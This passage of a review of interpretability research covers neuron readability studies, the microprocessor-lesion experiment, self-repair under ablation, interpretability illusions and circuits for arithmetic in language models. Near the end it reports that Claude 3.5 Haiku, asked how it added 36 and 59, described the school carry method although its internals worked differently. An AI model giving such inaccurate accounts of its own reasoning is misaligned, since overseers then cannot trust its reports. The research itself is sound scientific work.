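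*NeuronScope* (2026) instead sorted each neuron's activating inputs by meaning and described each group separately. It found about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In one neuron, it separated causal statements from uses of prepositions. This does not directly contradict the 90% estimate, because the two studies examined different models and differed in what they counted as separate meanings. Cammarata does not put much weight on the exact 90% figure, and gave a number because early readers of the essay wanted one.

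### Measurements in one model

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay with measurements of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The paper's five authors, including Cammarata, all work at Goodfire. The model is a mixture of experts, so each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

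The researchers first tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, this rise would lower the typical probability of the right token by about 6%. A description of a neuron's strong activations can therefore cover most of what the neuron does for the model's predictions. Most neurons are still useful, because different neurons are strongly active on different tokens.

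In each layer, that test left out the one expert that processes every token. With this expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). If all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough for the same loss. That is still a small minority, but the original figure makes the model look sparser than it is. Average loss can also hide serious damage to rare abilities if most tokens in the test are easy to predict.

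Tigges and colleagues then asked how many jobs each neuron has. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used its output. They grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron's main mode was for Colorado, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

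This definition of a job differs from the one most researchers used in 2023. Two pieces of text about unrelated subjects can belong to the same mode if the network handles them in the same way. The definition is sensible for studying how a network computes, but it will tend to give fewer jobs per neuron than counting topics would. Tigges and colleagues still found some polysemantic neurons.

Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, another model used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but that is an easy comparison, because even the vague description "American places" would distinguish passages about Colorado from most other writing.

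High accuracy on such a test can also coexist with many mistakes in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. It will correctly identify 95 of the 100, but also wrongly select

0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995

others, or more than 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

In a harder test, the researchers switched off the neuron, had a model predict its strong activations token by token from the description, and inserted the predictions instead. This undid 73% of the reversible damage. A vague description would not do so well here, because the predictions have to be about the right size as well as in the right place. But the researchers switched off only a single neuron, so we can't tell from this result how well the model would work if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once. The errors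 might largely cancel out, or each layer might magnify the errors of the one before.

A model also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that makes the neurons fire, but they may leave out other causes.

Such tests matter because plausible descriptions are easy to produce. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular methods can give convincing explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. A good score for a description is therefore much more informative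 when compared with the score the same procedure gives something without meaningful structure. Tigges and colleagues made one such comparison, using random directions in the same network.

Using a mixture-of-experts model may matter too. In two other such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective, so the sorting accounts for much of the apparent selectivity. This may not be true of the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Even if it is true there, the neuron still has a narrow job in practice, because it never has to process the other tokens. A description of that job would have to include what the router does.

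### What neurons write

Most descriptions of neurons cover the inputs that make them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, since the program is called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

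Each pole of a neuron always adds the same vector, scaled up or down, even when it fires for unrelated reasons. The neuron's job is readable if that vector has a coherent meaning. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so researchers can use much the same vocabulary to describe neurons in different layers.

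Researchers also examined how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which suggests that no single neuron stores the fact. However, the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

The description "adds John" is short partly because it leaves out when the neuron fires, which is harder to explain. A researcher would have to say how a mention of a password-cracking program leads the model to the name, and separately how a mention of a Gospel does. If the neuron helps to recall a hundred people called John, the full account of its inputs could be a list of a hundred facts.

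### Learned features that match neurons

Researchers who had given up on neurons may still have been studying them indirectly through transcoders. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate an MLP layer using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes back along another. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked whether both directions matched those of a single neuron pole. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted anything above about 0.6 or 0.7 as a match, which is far higher than two random directions would score.

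Across 13 transcoders for several families of models, many features in the later layers passed this test. In transcoders for the Gemma models, these features made up 6% of the late-layer dictionary for the smallest model and 37% for the largest. They fire much more often than the others, so they accounted for 58% and 83% of all feature activations, respectively. When the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random starting point, the features that matched neurons tended to reappear, while the others varied more. This suggests that many of the other features reflect the particular training run, even though many of them look interpretable.

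In early layers, however, few features matched neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled only the strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but when they sampled the whole range, neurons were noticeably harder to interpret. They also tested 1,500 two-word phrases. A transcoder had a feature that fired on the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the same model had a neuron that did so in almost none. In a larger mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20%. A neuron may therefore have a readable job that is too broad to isolate the concept a researcher wants.

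Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that models compress features in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons. Compressing in both places would create too much noise, and correcting it would probably take more capacity than the compression saved. This would explain why neurons might be cleaner than researchers had expected, and it would fit many of the 2026 results. But it also means that neurons receive their inputs through the compressed residual stream, so the connections between neurons may be harder to read than the neurons themselves.

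### The critics

One researcher called Cammarata's essay the most important AI paper of the year, but *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* gives three criticisms that MIT Technology Review reported in October, before the companion paper appeared. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who has defended interpretability research against sceptics, considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

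Potts's criticism was fair when the essay appeared, and Cammarata calls the essay a "working hypothesis", but the criticism is less fair to the measurements that followed. Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's figure could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata's is the share of neuron poles with a main job that somebody can name, while Hilton's is the share of a model's workings that anybody understands. ARC also has a demanding standard for understanding, by which even a network with 432 parameters remains unexplained.

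Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, that the findings are not a full solution, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Another objection is that a description that works on ordinary web text might fail on inputs nobody has tried. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that a major reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations. Rare modes that contribute almost nothing to the average loss could matter most there.

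Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, because models with readable neurons would make its methods more useful. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to want outside tests. Some evidence already comes from outside Goodfire. Arora and colleagues work at Transluce and Stanford, and researchers at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme did the studies of what neurons write and of transcoders. But the 90% estimate still rests on Goodfire's own audits. At the end of November, inneratom-ai was planning to test the estimate with a study in which people or models would label neurons.

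### From readable parts to an algorithm

Even if nearly every neuron has a job that fits in a sentence, the model could still be a bag of heuristics, with one readable rule per neuron. There would also be many sentences to read, since by inneratom-ai's count a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token.

Descriptions of parts also leave out how the parts combine. The three cells in the earlier example fired for a light (x), a tone (y) and both together (xy). A readout that fires when x + y − 2xy is greater than 0.5 detects when exactly one signal is present. If the weight on xy changes from −2 to −1, the readout detects when at least one is present. Each cell still does the job described, but the system computes something different.

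Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team as decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. The work on single neurons mostly concerns the decomposition. (The team has since moved much of its effort to more immediate safety problems.)

Networks trained on modular addition show how much the interactions between neurons can matter. The Clock and the Pizza algorithms both use similar wave-like neurons in the first layer, so you could describe each of those neurons perfectly and still not know which algorithm the network was running.

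## Lesions and tuning curves tested on a known machine

If researchers describe every neuron in a network and still can't say what it computes, the network may have no clean algorithm, or the researchers may be using the wrong methods. With a brain or a language model, it is hard to tell which, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a computer chip that engineers understand completely.

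They took the idea from a 2002 essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, "Can a biologist fix a radio?" Lazebnik imagined biologists shooting metal particles at many identical radios and recording which damaged part goes with which fault. Such a catalogue could be long and accurate without enabling anyone to repair a radio.

### The chip

The chip is the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's home video game console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, the switches that do the computing. A simulation built from this map reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. It generates about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, so Jonas and Kording could not attribute any failure to a shortage of data.

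The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. An instruction might add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The circuit that adds consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Most computer science students learn all this. The chip therefore contains a clean algorithm that people can read, and the only open question is whether the methods would find it.

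As behaviours, Jonas and Kording used three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing.

### Breaking one transistor at a time

They forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Lesions of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and lesions of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

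Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that any program can use, so none is specialised for a game. A neuroscientist might still conclude that some of the 186 transistors are specialised for Donkey Kong.

A broken adder shows how this mistake can happen. In binary, 5 + 2 is 0101 + 0010. No column contains two 1s, so there is nothing to carry, and an adder that can't carry still gives 0111, or 7. But for 5 + 3, which is 0101 + 0011, it gives 0110, or 6, instead of 8. If one game adds 5 and 3 while starting up and the others only add 5 and 2, the carrying circuit will look as if it exists only for that one game.

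The instructions that distinguish Donkey Kong from Space Invaders are in the memory that comes with each game, not in the chip, so no lesion of the chip could have revealed how Donkey Kong works.

### Recording from the chip

Jonas and Kording next treated each switch from off to on as a "spike", like the firing of a nerve cell, and plotted each transistor's spikes against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, some with a single clear peak, but none of the five they present has a direct role in setting the brightness. The curves probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the screen's brightness changed from one stage of the game to another.

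They then looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but the group was far from independent. This can happen with three coins if two are flipped and the third is placed heads up only when the first two differ. Any two of the coins look independent, but together they determine the third. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in nerve cells and often hope that it reveals how the cells interact. In the chip, the pattern appeared among very simple switches, so it reveals little about the mechanism.

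Averages over whole regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings. These were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording used the same averages to test for Granger causality, which asks whether the past of one signal, X, helps to predict another, Y. The test compares two models:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + a₂Y(t−2) + … + error

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + a₂Y(t−2) + … + b₁X(t−1) + b₂X(t−2) + … + error

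X "Granger-causes" Y if the past values of X and Y together predict Y better than Y's past values alone. The test correctly indicated that the instruction decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results. But it also indicated a link between two independent parts of the decoder, and in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

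The last method, matrix factorisation, used all the transistors at once. It approximates a table of their activity over time, X, as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

X ≈ WH

One table lists a few patterns of activity across the chip, and the other records how strong each pattern is at each moment. Jonas and Kording used six patterns, the number that gave the most interpretable results. Two of them followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but they don't explain how the chip decodes or adds. Jonas and Kording identified them by comparing the patterns with a list of 25 known signals, and neuroscientists have no such list for a brain.

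A map of the connections was more useful because it made the simulation possible. But an algorithm that sorted the transistors into "types" by their connections found several, although the chip physically has only one.

### What a failed search is worth

The study shows that these methods can miss an algorithm that exists, because the chip has a clean design. Their failure on a brain or a network is therefore weak evidence that there is none. This conclusion is narrower than the warning sometimes drawn from the study, that complex systems cannot be understood.

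How weak depends on how often a method succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose you think it equally likely that a network does or doesn't contain a clean algorithm. If a method detects such algorithms only 10% of the time and never reports one that isn't there, a failed search should barely change your mind:

P(algorithm | failure) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.47

If the method detects them 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.17. One chip isn't enough to establish the true rate, but the result suggests it was low for these methods.

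The games were poor probes, as Jonas and Kording grant, because each one mixes many operations. If the chip had repeated a single operation, such as addition, lesions could have pointed to the parts responsible. Knowing that processors contain adders, and searching for one, would also have helped. Researchers who study artificial networks can often isolate one operation and look for a specific mechanism. The modular addition network performs only one operation, and ablation worked well on it once Nanda and colleagues had a specific algorithm to test. The chip study is therefore a better argument against lesions without a hypothesis than against lesions in general.

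Most differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to study: its transistors are all alike, it has no random noise, and experimenters can reach every part. But engineers designed the chip to reuse one adder for every program, whereas evolution or training might tie parts more closely to particular behaviours, as in the fly's compass. Brains can also reassign work after damage. Artificial networks are like the chip in being easy to experiment on, but like brains in that nobody designed their internal procedures, so researchers need to test the methods on them directly.

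### Selective units and important units

The tuning curves on the chip were misleading because a transistor could follow the brightness without helping to produce it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, looked for a similar gap in networks that classify images. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

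μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then ablated each unit and measured how much worse the network did.

In a network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity barely predicted how much damage removing it caused (correlation 0.095). In a network that classifies small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. A neuron that looks like a cat detector may therefore matter little for recognising cats.

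The result does not apply to every readable neuron, because Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity for whole classes, not for features such as curves. A curve detector that helps to recognise a hundred kinds of object would have a low class-selectivity score. Removing one unit at a time also understates the importance of units whose function other units can also perform.

Their other main finding makes this second problem more serious. Networks that had to memorise some training images, because the labels were shuffled, lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Ablating single units may therefore reveal least about networks that have learned something general.

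### Networks that seem to repair themselves

Removing part of a language model often does less damage than expected. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. They measured how much each attention layer directly raised the score of the model's preferred answer, then replaced that layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt. The score should have fallen by at least the layer's direct contribution, since later layers might also have been relying on it, but it usually fell by less. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

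Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more after the ablation. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading answer but now lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off units at random during training, so dropout cannot explain why it learned to cope with missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. It was partial and erratic, and on some tokens it more than made up for the loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from a step that no one would describe as repair. Before producing an answer, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size, S. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies whatever is left:

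change in score = (S_before / S_after − 1) × score + (S_before / S_after) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it shrinks the stream by 2%. The score then changes by 0.31 − 0.51 = −0.20. The head looks less than half as important as it is, even though no other part of the network has reacted.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does: the parts that seem to step in were already working against the ablated part. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. Instead of simply removing these neurons' signal, they adjusted it by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral between true and false, and −1 is the signal for the opposite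 answer. The contribution E of a later neuron roughly followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

If "own" is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, for example, the neuron contributes −1 in the intact model and 0.5 when the signal is neutral. The neuron is a counterweight that follows the same rule at every dose, but an experimenter who saw only those two doses might think a backup had switched on. Of the 81 neurons and other directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between. The 81 were not a random sample, because the team chose directions linked to words for truth and falsity.

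Other work suggests that such opposition is common in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between the two contributions was about −0.2, so if they are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Finding a feature in one layer therefore doesn't show that the rest of the network uses it, since the next layer may remove it.

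### Ablating several parts together

Researchers can detect self-repair by removing more than one part. GPT-2's smallest version has three attention heads that copy the right name, "Tom", in the task with Ann and Tom. Removing all three reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Researchers would miss most of this compensation if they removed the heads one at a time.

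Testing every combination is impractical. The model has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, remove the known heads first, then measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining head has grown:

growth = (effect with the main heads removed) − (effect with the main heads present)

A backup has a small effect at first and a large one later, while an irrelevant head has a small effect both times. The number of tests grows only linearly with the number of heads. This method ranks a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When the researchers first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method does not simply pick out heads that matter whenever the model is impaired.

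This largely removes one weakness of single lesions, but only for researchers who already know the main parts. It also doesn't show whether the eight heads are dormant backups or counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same circuit, and the seven that followed their straight-line rule were all counterweights.

### Explanations that only look right

Other mistakes make researchers see too much order. Hendrycks and Hiscott's example of a BERT neuron whose meaning vanished on new data comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). Among Quora questions, the neuron responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and were about historical events, while those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

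The researchers asked annotators to look for a pattern in the ten sentences that most activated a neuron. Both annotators found one for 80% of neurons and 82% of randomly chosen directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the pattern changes with the dataset. Tigges and colleagues later guarded against both problems by using several datasets and comparing neurons with random directions.

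Interventions can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. A network turns an input x into three values and then an output y:

h = (x, 0, x)  and  y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, which reaches it through h₃. In normal runs, h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always zero. If we run the network on 3 and replace the part of h along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part from a run on 5, h changes from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The output matches that of a run on 5, as if the direction carried the input, although h₃ hasn't changed. It changed because the swap turned the difference in h₁ between the two runs into a change in h₂.

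Similarly, in GPT-2, swapping one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping the entire layer slightly increased it. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, which still reversed the preference on average.

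Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion also rules out some good explanations, and that the cases in real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that in the three-value network, a different choice of axes makes the supposedly false direction the true one. The dispute is partly about definitions, but comparing a direction with the whole layer is easy and would have indicated a problem in GPT-2.

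### Networks with nothing to find

If a method finds convincing structure in an untrained network, it can't be measuring only what training produced. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the descriptions predicted where the feature fired. In many settings, especially in larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models.

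The descriptions could have been correct, because a random network gives the same word the same starting vector each time, so a feature can reliably detect that word. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, scores fell almost to chance.

The trained models did differ in a way that the scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

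H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the feature's activity that falls on each token. A feature that fires only on "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random copies, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

Méloux and colleagues, who compared such results to the dead salmon, recommend also running every analysis on a randomised network. They also suggest randomising only some layers, to test whether those layers matter, and analysing a partly trained copy, to see whether the finding appeared early or late in training. When they applied a randomised control to classifiers that read information from a network's activations, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others shrank substantially.

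### Networks with a known answer

Testing a method on random networks can reveal false alarms, but to measure how often it misses a real algorithm, researchers need networks that contain a known one. Jonas and Kording proposed using the chip for the same purpose. In 2023, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program, such as one for sorting a list, into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then check a proposed explanation of the transformer against the program line by line.

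Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method could do well on them and fail on trained networks. InterpBench, which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a more realistic test. Its networks learn by gradient descent, but the training forces chosen parts to carry a program's intermediate values and discourages the other parts from affecting the output. The resulting networks probably have few of the backup components that make ordinary language models hard to study. Neither kind of network can show how common clean algorithms are, because people built the algorithms into both.

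Better experiments can't fix every weakness. Méloux and colleagues distinguish random error, measurements that don't match the claim, cases where several explanations fit equally well, and cases where no explanation of the permitted kind fits. More data reduces random error, and randomised controls catch many mismatched claims. Richer interventions, such as joint ablations, can separate some explanations that single ablations can't, though many explanations still fit the XOR networks. When no explanation of the permitted kind fits, researchers need a better idea of what to look for. Matrix factorisation describes the chip as a sum of patterns, but whether an adder carries depends on a combination of inputs, so no amount of extra recording would have made the sum look like an adder.

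## How language models add numbers and do other tasks

Addition is a good test for language models because people already know a clean algorithm for it, the school method of adding column by column. Most of the models discussed here can't follow that method directly. They treat each number up to some limit (999 in Llama 3.1 8B) as a single token, so the input doesn't show that 57 consists of a 5 and a 7, and they produce the whole answer in one step. Between 2024 and 2026, four research teams looked inside such models and gave four different descriptions of how they add.

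### A vote among narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. For a prompt such as 226 − 68, they replaced one component's activations with its activations from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96.

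In Llama 3 8B, 200 neurons in each of 16 MLP layers were enough to get most answers right. Many of them respond to a simple pattern. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. No single rule picks out the answer, but several together can. Suppose that four rules each give one point to the results they favour:

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
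|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The right answer, 158, wins although three of the four rules also favour 168. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. When the researchers ablated all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so a lack of applicable rules doesn't explain its mistakes. On the problems it got wrong, the rules gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

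The researchers acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves. A label such as "fires when the result is even" also fits many mechanisms, including more orderly ones.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They tested three models on every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

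The vector for a number a turned out to contain its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and its position along a line. A circle stretched along a line makes a helix, like a spring. In symbols, the vector is approximately a fixed grid of weights multiplied by

[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with a cosine and a sine for each T = 2, 5, 10, 100

On this account, the models add by rotation, like the Clock algorithm in small networks. To add 36 and 59 on the circle of ten, you start at 6 and move nine places to 5, the last digit of 95. If a circle of period T scores each candidate answer c by cos(2π(a + b − c)/T) and all four circles count equally, 95 scores 4, 96 scores 1.1 and 85 scores 3.8. But 95 and 195 get the same score, because 100 is a multiple of every period, so the model needs the line or something else to tell them apart.

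To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and inserted the fitted helix for a number from a second sum. This raised the score of the second sum's answer 86% as much as inserting the real activations did. A standard statistical compression with the same number of dimensions had 73% of the effect of the real activations, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no relevant effect. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 bring the two helices to the final position, MLPs in layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

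The evidence is weakest for the rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities but could not isolate that step. The Pizza algorithm shows that a network can compute the same outputs from the same inputs in another way. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

### Rough size and last digit

Researchers at Anthropic took a third approach, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder whose features each read from one layer and can write to all later ones. For a given prompt, they keep the model's own attention patterns and add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They then draw an attribution graph, in which each active feature is a point and each connection has the strength

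influence = (activation of the first feature) × (weight from the first to the second)

The connections into a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can trace an answer back to the prompt. They discard weak connections, group similar features, and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

The companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Given 36 + 59, the model works along parallel paths. One path estimates that something near 36 plus something near 60 is near 92. Another finds that the last digit is 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

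When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the right tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91, so this account is incomplete.

The features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" work like entries in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs them. Before its threshold, a feature's input is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second, g(a) + h(b). Therefore

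[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

Suppose a feature assigns a score to each of the two numbers being added and is active when the scores total more than zero. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both of those totals must be positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four scores, so at least one of them must also be positive, and the feature would respond to that pair too. The model therefore has to detect narrower combinations first and combine them in a later step.

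The model uses the same addition table outside arithmetic exercises. For example, the journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so its volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the model completes a citation to that volume, the "6 plus 9" features are active. Replacing them with "9 plus 9" features changed the predicted year to 1998. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the school method of carrying the 1.

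### Twenty-eight neurons

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model represents the months on a circle, but it doesn't find the answer by moving six places round it. It also adds first and then converts the sum when the question is about weekdays or hours.

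When Feucht and colleagues transplanted the part of layer 18's activations that carries the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Transplanting from a question about August into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Circles with periods of up to 100 can't distinguish those two numbers, and questions about months never require the hundreds digit. When the model gave the wrong month, the transplant still produced the right sum 63% of the time, so the error often came in converting the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model does this conversion.

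They found that 28 neurons, or 0.2% of layer 18, account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Ablating these neurons reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Ablating all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors with large numbers. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on a circle with that period. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

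These neurons also suggest how the model might perform the rotation. Each multiplies two inputs, and in the calendar tasks about 17 of the 28 take one input from each of the two numbers being added. The trigonometric identities require such products. However, the study does not show that the neurons follow the identities, and in ordinary sums both inputs respond to both numbers.

### One mechanism at several levels

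The four accounts mostly seem compatible. A neuron that obeys a narrow rule can also be one part of a wave:

| Responds when the sum | As a wave |
|---|---|
| Is odd | Period 2 |
| Is close to 92 | Period 100, with its peak at 92 |
| Ends in 5 | Periods 2, 5 and 10 added together |
| Starts with 9 | No simple wave |

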